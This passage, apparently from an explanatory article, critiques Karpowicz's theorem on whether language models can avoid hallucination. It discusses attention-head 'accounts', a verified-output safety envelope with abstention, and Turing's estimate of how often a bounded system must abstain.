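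The current text is much more cautious. It describes the conclusion as conditional and states that the theorem is not a claim about every model or every query. Karpowicz also acknowledges that the proof never uses the requirement that parts have a reason to participate. The accounts can balance if honesty only has to be each part's best strategy on average, rather than regardless of what the other parts report. The obstacle also disappears if some possible answer can express all of the relevant truth.

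Even in this form, the model fits real systems poorly. Attention heads do not collect payments or choose what to report. Training adjusts them together to reduce a single measure of error, so they have no competing interests. Karpowicz proposes ways to interpret the payments, for instance as shares of attention, but leaves experiments to later work.

The accounts also have little to do with whether an answer is true. One of Karpowicz's examples of contested knowledge is a medical question for which several attention heads encode the same warning about a drug. That overlap prevents the accounts from balancing, but it would probably make the answer more reliable. In a separate theorem about transformers, the design behind most language models, an imbalance always remains. Dividing the same network into parts differently changes the size of the imbalance but not the output. Karpowicz accepts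 that the imbalance alone can't show whether an answer is unsupported.

An example from the first version also weakens its original claim. In it, a model has information that two countries were negotiating and that one of them wanted a trade agreement, but has none about the outcome. It can give those two facts and add that it doesn't have the outcome. Karpowicz's only objection to this answer is that it may seem less satisfying than an invented treaty.

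The safety envelope is the part of the paper most relevant to a bound, and the impossibility theorem does not affect it. But Karpowicz adds a warning about the envelope: a checker that can judge every possible claim must in effect be able to determine everything the evidence entails.

### The price of a guarantee

Together, these results allow a guarantee in a closed domain where someone has verified the permitted statements, software can check every output against them, and the system may abstain. They do not extend that guarantee to a system that must cover every truth in an open domain it knows only from valid examples.

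Turing's estimate gives a rough measure of the coverage a bounded system loses. Suppose an operator turns the 10,000 statements about lunches into a table, and people ask about lunches in the same proportions as the text mentions them. About 20% of their questions will concern a lunch that is not in the table. The bounded system would have to abstain on these questions, whereas a calibrated model would make up answers to most of them.

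Collecting more text may not close the gap. Kalai and Vempala point out that in many kinds of data, the share of items that appear exactly once stays constant as the collection grows. If lunches follow that pattern, a table built from a million statements would still miss about a fifth of the questions. The clinic's table has no such gap, because the clinic decides who works when and can record every shift.
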